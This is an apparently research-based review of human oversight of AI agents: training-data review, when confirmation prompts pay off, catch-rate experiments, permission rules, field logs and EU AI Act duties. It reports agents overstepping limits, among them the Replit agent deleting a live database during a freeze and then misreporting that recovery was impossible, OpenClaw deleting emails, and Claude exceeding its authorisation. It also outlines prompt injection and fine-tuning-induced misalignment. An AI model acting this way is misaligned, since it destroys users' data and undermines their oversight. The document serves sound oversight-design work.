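After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the team's test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and people also found the answers more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was weak even for 2023, so a current model would have less room to improve. A model trained on a single combined ranking became more helpful but gained much less in safety, though the team trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the labels were not the only difference. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) found a similar advantage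 for separate labels on shared question-answer pairs, but it also changed both the training method and the labels.

The annotation results are clearer evidence for asking about helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. When the researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. However, annotators initially found it hard to rank a harmful answer as helpful, so the team had to write guides with examples.

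### A review procedure for the clinic

The clinic could combine these findings into four steps before it puts a fine-tuned assistant into use.

| Step | What the clinic does | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A nurse or doctor corrects each letter next to the message it answers | Editing itself, in medicine and translation, where people missed many errors |
| Approve | She decides separately whether the letter is safe and whether it is a good example | Separate questions for ranking answers, but not for approving letters |
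| Second review | A colleague checks a sample | Whether it finds faults, but not whether the trained model improves |
| Test the model | Staff compare the new assistant with the old one, including on unrelated subjects | Whether tests reveal effects that researchers already know about |

None of these studies tested the four steps together. *Delulu* (2026) is the closest example of the first two. Three experts reviewed 1,957 pairs of correct and faulty code that had already passed automated checks. They accepted 1,744 unchanged, edited 207 and rejected 6. A program then rechecked every edit, and the clinic could do the same for doses and dates. But the experts saw which version was labelled correct, which may have influenced them. The examples were also for testing models rather than training them.

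Approving a letter for training should be a separate decision from approving it for sending, because a letter that was right when it was sent, such as one about the failed phone line, can still be a bad training example.

For the second review, Dai and colleagues inspected at least 10% of every batch and required 90% agreement before accepting it. A random sample can show whether a reviewer has misunderstood the task, but it easily misses rare errors such as a wrong dose. The clinic should therefore have a second doctor read every letter about medicines and use random samples for the rest. The second doctor should not see the first doctor's verdict before giving her own.

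Second reviews find faults that earlier checks miss. For *VEILED-SH* (2026), a set of test messages about self-harm, two researchers reviewed 270 messages that a language model had rewritten and a program had checked. They estimated that about 10% of the rewrites changed how serious the message was. They agreed only weakly on which ones (kappa = 0.32), so a single reviewer would probably have flagged a different set.

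Only the last step can reveal side effects of data that look harmless. Staff should ask the new assistant about subjects outside the training letters, pressure it to lie, and check that it still refuses dangerous requests. They should use the same standing instructions as in daily work, because the wolf-loving students seemed almost normal when tested without theirs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends comparing the assistant with a model trained on matched harmless data, which helps separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Saving several versions during training would also let the clinic go back to one from before the problem appeared.

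If a test fails, the clinic can look for the cause in the data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined a model that, after preference training, had begun to obey requests to say something harmful. Its method linked this behavior to training examples such as a request for a medieval insult, where the preferred answer called a man "dumber than a turnip". Many reviewers would have accepted that answer as a joke.

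Further training may also repair a misaligned model. After insecure code had misaligned a model, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well on the unrelated questions, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. An assistant that had learned wrong doses would therefore need correct letters about doses, and a doctor would have to check those as well.

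## Experiments on people who confirm an agent's actions

An assistant trained on flawless letters can still cancel the wrong appointment. Asking a receptionist to confirm each cancellation could prevent this, but she would have to review every correct one too. Whether that is worth her time depends on how many mistakes she would notice.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

Asking pays when the loss that a prompt prevents on average exceeds the cost of the interruption:

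p · c · L > k

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, c is the catch rate, L is the loss if the harmful action runs, and k is the loss from interrupting someone. Eric Horvitz proposed similar calculations for deciding whether a program should offer its user a service, as Zhou, Roy and colleagues note in *When Should Users Check?* (2026).

In an invented example, one in 1,000 proposed cancellations is wrong, staff spend 8 hours correcting each wrong one, and a prompt takes 10 seconds. Without prompts, the clinic loses an average of 28.8 seconds per proposed cancellation.

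| Catch rate | Average loss prevented by a prompt | After subtracting 10 seconds | Loss at which a prompt breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 25.6 seconds | +15.6 seconds | 3 hours |
| 13.6% | 3.9 seconds | −6.1 seconds | 20 hours |
| 5% | 1.4 seconds | −8.6 seconds | 56 hours |

If the receptionist catches 89% of the mistakes, a prompt saves about 26 seconds, well over the time it takes. At 13.6%, it saves about 4 seconds, which is less than the time it takes. With these stakes, the receptionist has to catch at least 35% of the mistakes for a prompt to save time overall.

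The formula leaves out correct actions that people refuse. If the receptionist refuses one correct cancellation in ten and each refusal wastes a minute, the average time spent per prompt rises from 10 to 16 seconds. She would then have to catch 56% of the mistakes.

When the possible loss is very large, a prompt can be worthwhile even if people rarely notice mistakes. If a wrong cancellation wasted 100 hours, a receptionist who caught only 5% of mistakes would still save more time than the prompts took. But the other 95% would go through, so the action can still be unsafe even when the rule shows that asking is worthwhile.

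### One dangerous command per tester

The catch rates in the table come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve its commands one at a time. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocks commands that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

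To compare people with the automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%).

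| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little, because testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands (about 5%) that the check missed. With the clinic's invented stakes, a check this good would leave an average loss of about 3 seconds per action, and adding a 10-second prompt after it would reduce that loss by less than 0.2 seconds.

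People probably do better in daily work than they did in the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so the command threatened nothing of their own, and a tester who realised this had little reason to refuse it. A receptionist who will have to explain a missed scan to Mrs Hill has more reason to read the prompt.

The comparison also favoured the check, because Anthropic had designed it to recognise dangerous commands like these. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its check blocked in this comparison. The company was testing its own product and published the results to support making auto mode the default. These objections probably don't explain the 75-percentage-point gap, but they are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of people in general.

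Anthropic also had other companies test the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the check is safer than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

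Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. For example, the instructions for testing a program might tell the agent to first fetch some files with a tool that secretly steals data. That step would look routine to a person as well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so it matters what would help them notice more problems.

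### Fewer prompts

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. If attention runs out, each unnecessary prompt makes a later, important one less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewers who tire. Asking them about every action let more dangerous actions through than asking about roughly two thirds of them, although this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire.

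Fatigue can't fully explain the testers' results, since they missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have included a larger share of careless ones, because approving everything immediately is faster than reading each prompt. This could account for part of the decline.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

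One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had chosen in advance eight actions that could run without approval. The participants reviewed the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

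| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

With automated review, participants saw fewer prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, yet they blocked slightly fewer of the excessive actions. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. The finding suggests that the main reason to remove prompts in short sessions is to save time.

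The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action involving private information went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked all of these actions without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

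It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more when prompted. They were prompted only about actions that their own rules had referred back to them, so their approval rates are not directly comparable with those of the other groups. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. The difference in total blocking between the rules group and the automated review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

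Some of the approvals were hardly mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of the people who saw the prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The study counts this as excessive because nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it. The 60% block rate for excessive actions therefore isn't comparable with the 13.6% figure for dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Participants also felt equally in control under all three designs, so the clinic shouldn't use its staff's sense of control as a measure of protection.

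A rule can safely reduce prompts only if it covers cases the clinic understands in advance. The clinic could let the assistant send appointment reminders without asking and forbid it to cancel any scan less than two days away. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which people can stop them. The clinic could adapt this by holding a cancelled slot for an hour before offering it to another patient. This would reduce the harm from a wrong cancellation even if no one noticed it immediately.

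### Visible consequences

A person can't catch a harmful action if the prompt doesn't reveal the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) criticises approval prompts for showing commands rather than their effects on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. At the clinic, the receptionist would know what she was agreeing to if the prompt read "Cancel Mrs Hill's scan on Tuesday and offer the slot to another patient", but not if it read "Set booking 48213 to status 0".

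Sometimes the harm comes from an earlier step. Suppose the clinic's manager tells the assistant to send an insurer only monthly totals. The assistant compiles a file from full patient records, then asks to send "report.csv" to the insurer. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the patient details the manager wanted to keep private.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Many of their scenarios were built around this problem. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful actions, which gave 960 decisions in total.

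| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Its exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

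The statement on the last screen connected the facts without calling the action a violation. In the insurer example, it might read "This file was built from full patient records and will go to the insurer." The reviewer still had to compare the statement with the original instructions.

Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the effect of organising it is less certain. After adjusting for task differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the data are consistent with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers using either screen approved 7 of 30 harmful actions. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

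The consequence screen raised the catch rate to 76%, from 45% with the short description, but took about 17 seconds longer to read. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the extra time is worthwhile only when the harm would be worse than losing about 15 hours. The clinic should therefore reserve detailed screens for its most serious actions, such as sending medical records outside the clinic.

Half of the actions in this experiment were harmful, so reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. A receptionist who sees one wrong cancellation in 1,000 would probably catch a smaller share of the errors with any of these screens. The ranking of the screens is more useful to the clinic than the catch rates.

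### Mistakes that look like success

An agent's work can also pass every visible test and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it contained a defect that the visible tests missed. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

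Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the team had results, or 39%. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were reviewing finished code rather than approving an action before it ran, but the result is a reason to be wary of people's own accounts of how carefully they check an agent's actions.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful on the next task. When a task with a hidden defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% compared with 39%), so any effect was probably brief.

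After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since no comparison group did the second half without feedback, but telling people what they missed takes little effort and is worth trying.

The clinic could rarely do this with real mistakes. If one cancellation in 1,000 is wrong, a receptionist who approves 20 a day would see about one mistake every ten weeks of work. But the clinic could plant fictitious cancellations, like the known errors in doctors' drafts, and tell the receptionist afterwards if she approved one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this method for people who oversee agents. Fifty tests would measure a catch rate of 35% to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 89% or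 5%. The tests might also keep her more alert, since she would see mistakes more often.

### Whole plans and checks during a task

If the assistant has to move 12 appointments because a doctor is ill, the receptionist could approve each change separately or review the whole new schedule. Each change may be reasonable by itself even if the new schedule gives two patients the same slot. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested an assistant that let people edit, add and split the steps of its plan before it carried them out, and concluded that a good plan is essential for execution. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or just disagree with them more often. Neither source measured whether people catch more harmful steps in a plan than in separate prompts.

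A plan can't reveal errors that the agent makes later, so the clinic also has to decide when to check during a task. Many agents work through all the steps alone and show only the result. If it's wrong, the user has to find the first error, explain the correction and wait while the agent repeats everything from that step onwards. Zhou and colleagues calculate which check points minimise the expected time. If the user has verified step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is:

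T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error up to j) · T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · (diagnose + correct + redo + T*(m − 1))

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. T*(j) is the shortest expected time from a verified step j to the end. A program works backwards from the last step, choosing the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point.

Whether a check saves time depends mostly on how accurate the agent is. Suppose a task has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, as in one of the team's tests. There is a 41% chance of an error in the first four steps. If there is one, a check after step four saves the agent from redoing the last four steps, which take 80 seconds, so the check saves about 33 seconds on average. If the agent got each step right 99% of the time, the check would save only about 3 seconds, and a 10-second prompt would take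 longer than the time it saved.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 participants and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with checks at the calculated points and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

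Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time than in the other condition because people had to consider only the latest steps.

The experiment measured time, not how often people caught errors. The formula assumes that people always recognise an error when the agent asks them to check, but in the team's preliminary study they missed the error in 5 of 40 trials. The agent was also unreliable. Only about a third of its complete runs were expected to be free of errors, so a better agent would need fewer checks.

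For steps that nobody can undo, preventing errors also matters more than saving time. Checking the 12 appointments late might be efficient, but other patients could have taken the slots by then. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. They also suggest reviewing the plan beforehand, because early errors often come from a misunderstood goal. The receptionist could approve the whole schedule first, then confirm only the changes that would release a scarce slot.

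### Leaving the agent to decide when to ask

Instead of designing any of this, the clinic could tell the assistant to ask whenever asking seems necessary. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models are good at deciding when to ask. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives the model an instruction and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The reference answer was the majority choice of three computer science students, who agreed with each other only moderately.

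The ten models matched the students' choice in 51% to 73% of scenarios. When most of the students would not have acted, the models acted in 20% to 59% of trials. But agreement with the students was a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checked for risky words and for phrases suggesting missing information, and it matched the students' choice more often than eight of the ten models did.

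To test judgement more directly, the benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in only one respect, such as whether the action is reversible or how much is at stake. The keyword rule changed its decision in 9 of them, while the models responded to the difference in 46% to 71%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet raising the stakes (L in the decision rule) didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this. About half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, so they don't isolate the effect of a single factor.

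Models also asked less often when they had to do the task themselves. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged 48 proposed actions, it chose to ask for permission 47.5% of the time. When it was given the same scenarios as tasks, with tools to carry them out, it asked the user a question in only 4.2% of runs. The rate fell for all ten models. The cause is unclear because the second test also did not show the proposed action or mention permission. But a clinic that tested its assistant by asking "Would you check before doing this?" could easily overestimate how often the assistant would check.

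The wording of the question also matters. When a model only asked for permission and received the answer "Yes, go ahead with that action", it acted in 117 of 120 cases. When its question offered an alternative, it acted on the same answer only 65% of the time. If the assistant asks "Shall I cancel Tuesday's scan or move it to Thursday?", a "yes" button doesn't let the receptionist choose between the two.

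Clear rules worked much better than general judgement. Three of the models scored between 97% and 100% on additional cases where a written policy determined the right decision. These cases were simple, so an assistant may not follow such a rule as reliably during a long task. The clinic should decide for itself which cancellations need confirmation, and have the booking software hold them until the receptionist answers, whether or not the assistant asks.

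## Field records of confirmation: logs, interviews and incidents

Anthropic's hired testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but they weren't protecting their own code. Logs from ordinary Claude Code users don't have this weakness. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article from early 2026, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code showed them.

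### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate of 97% may mean that people have stopped reading, or only that nearly every request was harmless. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that people refuse anyway, perhaps because they have changed their minds. Then:

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. Users who catch every harmful request will approve 96.9% of all requests, and users who catch none will approve 97.0%, a difference too small to distinguish the two groups.

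Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure may have risen from 93% to 97% because users became careless or because Claude proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic may also have changed how it counted, since neither article explains the method.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged which actions were irreversible, and almost half of all the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. If the clinic's share were similar and its software required confirmation only for irreversible actions, staff would see 8 prompts per 1,000 actions.

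The 39% for plans does at least show that people still say no when they have something to decide.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy people. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Some 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is practically the same because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts left after users had removed many of them.

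### From approving to watching

People may keep supervising an agent after they stop approving its actions. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Counting a turn as the work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops, they interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

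Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner approves each step before it runs, so she seldom has a reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. At the clinic, the receptionist would eventually keep the schedule open and stop the assistant when she saw something odd, instead of confirming each change.

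The logs fit this account but don't establish it. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the figures five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who use the tool that heavily may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users have to approve each action unless they change the default, so automatic approval may have grown partly because people found the setting.

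Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include preventing damage, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. Experienced users' higher interruption rate is therefore good evidence that they steer the agent, but weaker evidence that they would stop a dangerous action.

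Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Only 11% of these stops were requests for approval, while 35% offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and Pochampally's tests raised the same doubt about other models.

Watching also has limits that approval doesn't. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in 1,000 had grown to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Deleting a record takes less than a second, so a person watching sees it only after it has happened. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because programmers can test the result before releasing it. The receptionist could safely rely on watching when the assistant rearranges appointments that she can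 put back, but not when it gives away scarce scan slots.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared how much harm manual approval and auto mode let through, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the severity of the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Unrequested harm of 7 or more appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and there was a gap at every level of severity.

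These were real projects, unlike those in the experiment with testers, but users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still opt-in, and the people who turned it on may have been more skilled or working on projects where mistakes would do less damage.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ between modes even when the amount of harm is the same. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the monitoring flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share with serious harm would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 sessions in auto mode, perhaps because it reacted to milder problems there, the share would be 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

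Using a model as the grader is a smaller worry. A model that misjudges severity will probably do so in both groups, which would make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one, unless the model judged the same action differently depending on the mode.

Users in the manual approval sessions may not have read every command. Many users had rules that skip the prompt, so some of the harmful actions in these sessions may have run without one. The comparison is therefore between an automated check and confirmation as people use it in practice, and careful confirmation might do much better.

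Anthropic could get a clearer answer from its own policy change. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, but left it optional for large companies for now. Many people in the first group will have moved to auto mode without choosing it, so comparing how the rate of harm changed in the two groups would remove much of the bias, provided Anthropic counted harm in all sessions.

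The automated check did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what an employee had authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up" has not agreed to overwrite a project's shared history. The check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from ordinary work.

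Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so confirmation does stop real mistakes, though Anthropic doesn't report how many. Anthropic also concedes that the automated check is arguably worse than confirmation for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

### How practitioners decide

A log doesn't record why somebody pressed "yes". In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table gives some of the survey answers, and respondents could choose more than one.

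| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Looks harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Looks harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Three quarters of these volunteers say they look harder at risky requests, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The two groups are different, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that people overestimate how carefully they read. If people do check risky requests more closely, they are using limited attention sensibly, and taking less care over routine prompts would do little harm.

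The same doubt applies to the limits people say they set. Almost 62% of the respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrator rights. When Yan's participants wrote actual rules, few chose "never" for private information. They didn't work in software, though, which may explain part of the difference.

Interviewees gave reasons for careless approval that had little to do with trust. One complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code and releasing it once it passed a test. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The warning also applies to a clinic that stores confirmations as yes/no labels.

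A refusal can be hard to interpret as well. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals. Similarly, if the receptionist refuses to let the assistant cancel Mrs Hill's scan, it might move the scan to next month instead. The receptionist needs one button for "not this way" and another for "leave this appointment alone", and the booking software has to enforce the second.

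Permissions also can't express everything a user wants. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, without exceeding its permissions. Over half of the survey's respondents wanted finer control over what agents can reach, and a similar share wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Such a record makes mistakes easier to find and undo, though it doesn't prevent them.

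### Would a confirmation have helped?

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the user, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had put a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them.

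No confirmation took place in this incident. Lemkin had told the agent to check with him first, but nothing in the software held the command back until he answered. A prompt enforced by the software would probably have helped if it had named the live database, because any change during a freeze is unexpected. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. A prompt written by the agent could be wrong in the same way, so the software that carries out the action should supply the description of what it will do.

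Replit's fixes depend less on a person paying attention. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery functions and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. With separate databases, the same mistake during development would have destroyed test data rather than live data, even if Lemkin wasn't watching.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 while trying out the agent OpenClaw on her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It worked well for weeks on a test inbox, then deleted more than 200 messages from her main one. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her request for confirmation was again only an instruction,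 and she stepped in too late for those messages because she could stop the agent only from another device.

Anthropic's examples show what a confirmation prompt would have to contain. The first three rows are adapted from its log of agent mistakes, and the last two are actions that the automated check blocked inside the company. The right-hand column is an inference about what a person would have needed to see.

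| The task | What Claude tried to do | What the prompt would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program) | Delete branches on the remote server | That the branches were not just local copies |
| Cancel the user's computing job | Delete the job with the most similar name | Whose job it was |
| Put a program into service | Retry with verification switched off after a check failed | That a check had failed |
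| Upload a report to an internal drive | Publish it on a public site after the upload failed | That the site was public |
| Set up read-only access to billing | Assign a role with full administrative control | What the role permits |

A user who had asked Claude to cancel her job would probably have approved a prompt asking to cancel a job. The same thing could happen at the clinic if two patients are called Hill. The prompt "Cancel Mrs Hill's appointment?" would not prevent the mistake, but adding a date of birth might.

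Cases like these can't show how often confirmation works, because people don't post when an agent leaves their database intact, and Anthropic chose its examples to illustrate what its check is for.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

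- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

These duties do not apply yet. For many high-risk systems they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them a few days before then. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in certain listed fields, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only books appointments is probably not a high-risk system, but the list of duties is still useful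 to a clinic. Yue's agent, for example, would have failed on the last one.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. Anthropic argues that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in the question, but the approval logs contain no evidence that more prompts would make people safer.

The duty concerning automation bias is the hardest to put into practice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on providers and doing too little about design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, and a warning in the provider's manual would do little to change that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard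 to define when oversight is effective, or when people recognise their own bias. The share of planted errors that people catch could be used to measure effectiveness, though the article sets no minimum.

Article 14 requires confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. If each person catches half of the false matches and their misses are independent, together they will catch 75%. If both tend to trust the system in the same cases, the second person will add much less.

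## Field records of implicit signals and quick reactions in live products

Unlike someone answering a confirmation prompt, people who click on a link or rephrase a request usually aren't trying to tell a developer anything, so the developer has to interpret their behaviour. Developers of search engines faced this problem long before developers of chatbots did.

### What a click means

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. This could simply mean that Google had put the better result first, so the team ran a second experiment with 22 students, secretly swapping the top two results for one group and reversing the whole list for another. Separate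 judges ranked the results by relevance.

Position itself affected which results students clicked on. When students in the swapped group clicked on only one of the top two results, they chose the first in 15 of 16 cases where the judges considered it better, and in 10 of 17 cases where the judges considered it worse. When the whole list was reversed, students clicked on less relevant results on average. A click therefore depends on where the result appeared and what else was on the page, so it doesn't show that the result is good.

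Clicks are more reliable as comparisons. People mostly read the list from top to bottom, so somebody who clicks on the third result has probably seen the first two. The team inferred that the third result was better than each one the student had skipped. These inferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule worked about as well when the list was reversed.

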